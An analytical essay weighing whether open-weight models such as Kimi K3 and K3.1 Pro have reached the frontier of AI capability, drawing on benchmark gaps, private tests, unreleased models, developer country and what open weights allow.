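After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap, conventionally put at six to eight months, had narrowed to "a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). He was right on the Intelligence Index, where scaling01 estimates a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or five to seven weeks. On the ECI, K3 was more than four months behind, and Raschka's figure of 95 days is in between. Fedasiuk's claim fits K3.1 Pro better, since that model was nine weeks behind when its weights came out.

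Cloutier and colleagues argue that the long-term trend also favours open-weight models. For each era of language models, they measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agentic era, Moonshot AI took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But the trend rests on only three data points, and the result depends on which closed model counts as the first. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, for example, which came out only weeks after Opus 4.5.

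Open-weight models win some tests. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The selection is open to objection, because 24 of the tests measured vision or agentic work and scaling01 found none of serious mathematics, long inputs or cybersecurity. A model can also win individual tests without being near the best overall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 77.0 on the coding test DeepSWE in Moonshot AI's table, ahead of every closed model listed, but it scored 15.7 on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1.

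The most practical of the three reasons is that people use open-weight models for the same work as the leading models. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that earned Anthropic most of its revenue. They also report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Heavy use shows that the models are good enough for many customers at their price, but not that they are as good as the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work.

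The three claims are mostly true, and they support the conclusion if "frontier" includes models a few months behind the best ones. They can't show that an open-weight model is as good as those models.

### The argument that they are not

scaling01 concluded in July that Chinese models had not caught up and were not on course to do so. Others share parts of this view, and the full argument is that open-weight models do worse on unseen tests, are uneven across subjects, are less reliable, and compete only with the models that American laboratories choose to release.

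Epoch AI lists weaker results on private tests as a reason its four-month estimate may be too short. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot AI's competitor Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to benchmarks in a way that harmed its performance elsewhere. Amazon's results seem to confirm the suspicion for K3.1 Pro. It had the highest score on the public DeepSWE, at 77.9%, but scored only 58.6% on AI SWE, a set of software tasks that Amazon keeps out of training. Opus 5.5 scored higher on AI SWE (85.3%) than on DeepSWE (71.3%).

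The older closed models in the table also fell. Between the two tests, the odds of success fell by a factor of 2.5 for K3.1 Pro, 2.2 for Opus 4.8 and 1.8 for GPT-5.5. The simplest explanation is that AI SWE still separates strong models from the strongest, and DeepSWE no longer does. Open-weight models have also sometimes done well on private tests. In July, Artificial Analysis reported ratings of 1543 for K3 and 1574 for Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win only about 54% of direct comparisons with K3.

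Amazon's private tests raise a doubt about Ergo as well. Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on all three but loses to it on eight of the nine public tests. Moonshot AI may have trained for the public tests, or Ergo may suit Amazon's tasks because Amazon built both the model and the tasks. Only a private test from a third party could distinguish between these explanations.

Open-weight models aren't the only ones with uneven scores. In Moonshot AI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 40.0 on Terminal-Bench-Science, about 2 points above K3.1 Pro. Fable 5.1 was tied for first place on the Intelligence Index in September, and hardly anyone would have denied that it was a frontier model. Yet it would have been excluded by a rule that a frontier model must score within 20 points of the best model in every subject. K3.1 Pro's low science score is therefore a weaker objection to calling it a frontier model than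 it first appears, and much of the gap is the same three-month lag seen in one subject. Its ProgramBench score is a stronger objection, because it was 22 points below Fable 5.1's 53.5.

Clark also thinks open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. His evidence is the British government's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow cybersecurity tasks. Amazon's test of very long tasks shows a similar weakness. K3.1 Pro completed 13.1% of them, compared with 60.1% for Opus 5.5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.2.

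But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, two of the best closed models of the spring, completed only 7.3% and 5.7% of the tasks. The leading closed models improved greatly within about six months, and K3.1 Pro hasn't caught up. This supports the claim that open-weight models trail on long tasks, but it doesn't show that they have a lasting defect or whether they repeat their successes.

The argument from unreleased models is the hardest to test. In July, scaling01 wrote that K3 appeared to have caught up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, and that nobody would be talking about catching up once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were out. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and nine weeks later Raschka's data showed K3.1 Pro level with it, which counts against that prediction. The broader point about unreleased models still holds, because Anthropic has since reported having stronger ones.

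Cloutier and colleagues reply that AI companies have held models back before. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 at 114 days. If delays have become shorter, that change can't explain why open-weight models now seem to catch up faster. Moonshot AI presumably has unreleased models too, and a verdict meant for buyers should exclude those of every company.

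The sceptics are right that no open-weight model equals the best closed ones, and the gap is wide on long tasks and scientific work. But that doesn't justify denying K3.1 Pro the frontier label under a definition that allows even a six-month lag.

### Why country is not a criterion

The developer's country can't make a model more or less capable, because the same model file gives the same answers in Beijing and Seattle if the hardware and settings are the same. Country seems to matter because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American ones closed. For years, comparing open with closed models was therefore almost the same as comparing China with the United States. Ergo, which is both American and open-weight, now makes it possible to separate the two. By Raschka's measure, it is about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

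A developer's country affects the evidence available about its models. The American government, which has an interest in the result, has tested Chinese models more publicly than Mistral's, and owners of private tests are often unwilling to send them to a Chinese company's service. Readers also tend to trust developers from their own country. Amazon's claim to lead on its own hidden tasks deserves the same caution as Moonshot AI's claims about its internal benchmarks.

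A buyer may still have good reasons to care where a model comes from, including export rules, security policy and censorship of political subjects. These can rule out a purchase, but they are separate from whether the model is a frontier model. The buyer can address some of them by running the weights on its own machines, so that no prompts go to the developer.

### What openness changes

Open weights make a model easier to check, because evaluators can run their own copy in private. Hardware limits who can do this. The files for Kimi K3, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Mistral offers a compressed version of Large 4 that runs on four of Nvidia's B200 chips, so more organisations can test it independently.

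The weights don't reveal what was in the training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the formal definition of open source AI requires. An evaluator therefore can't search the training data for test questions and has to look for contamination with fresh tests, as with a closed model.

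Buyers can also fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data. A hospital might train Mistral Large 4 on its own records and get better results for its own work than with a stronger general model. But the fine-tuned model is a new model with its own scores, and it may be worse at other tasks. Evaluators shouldn't count possible gains from fine-tuning when they judge the original, just as they wouldn't credit a closed model with its developer's next update.

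Finally, nobody can recall released weights. If Anthropic or OpenAI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, it can block requests or withdraw the service. Clark points out that most AI policy relies on this kind of control, and that releasing a model as strong as K3 removes it. Moonshot AI could act only before the release, which is why it cut the hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, as Constantin reports. It can publish a safer version later, but existing copies will keep working as they did on 4 November.
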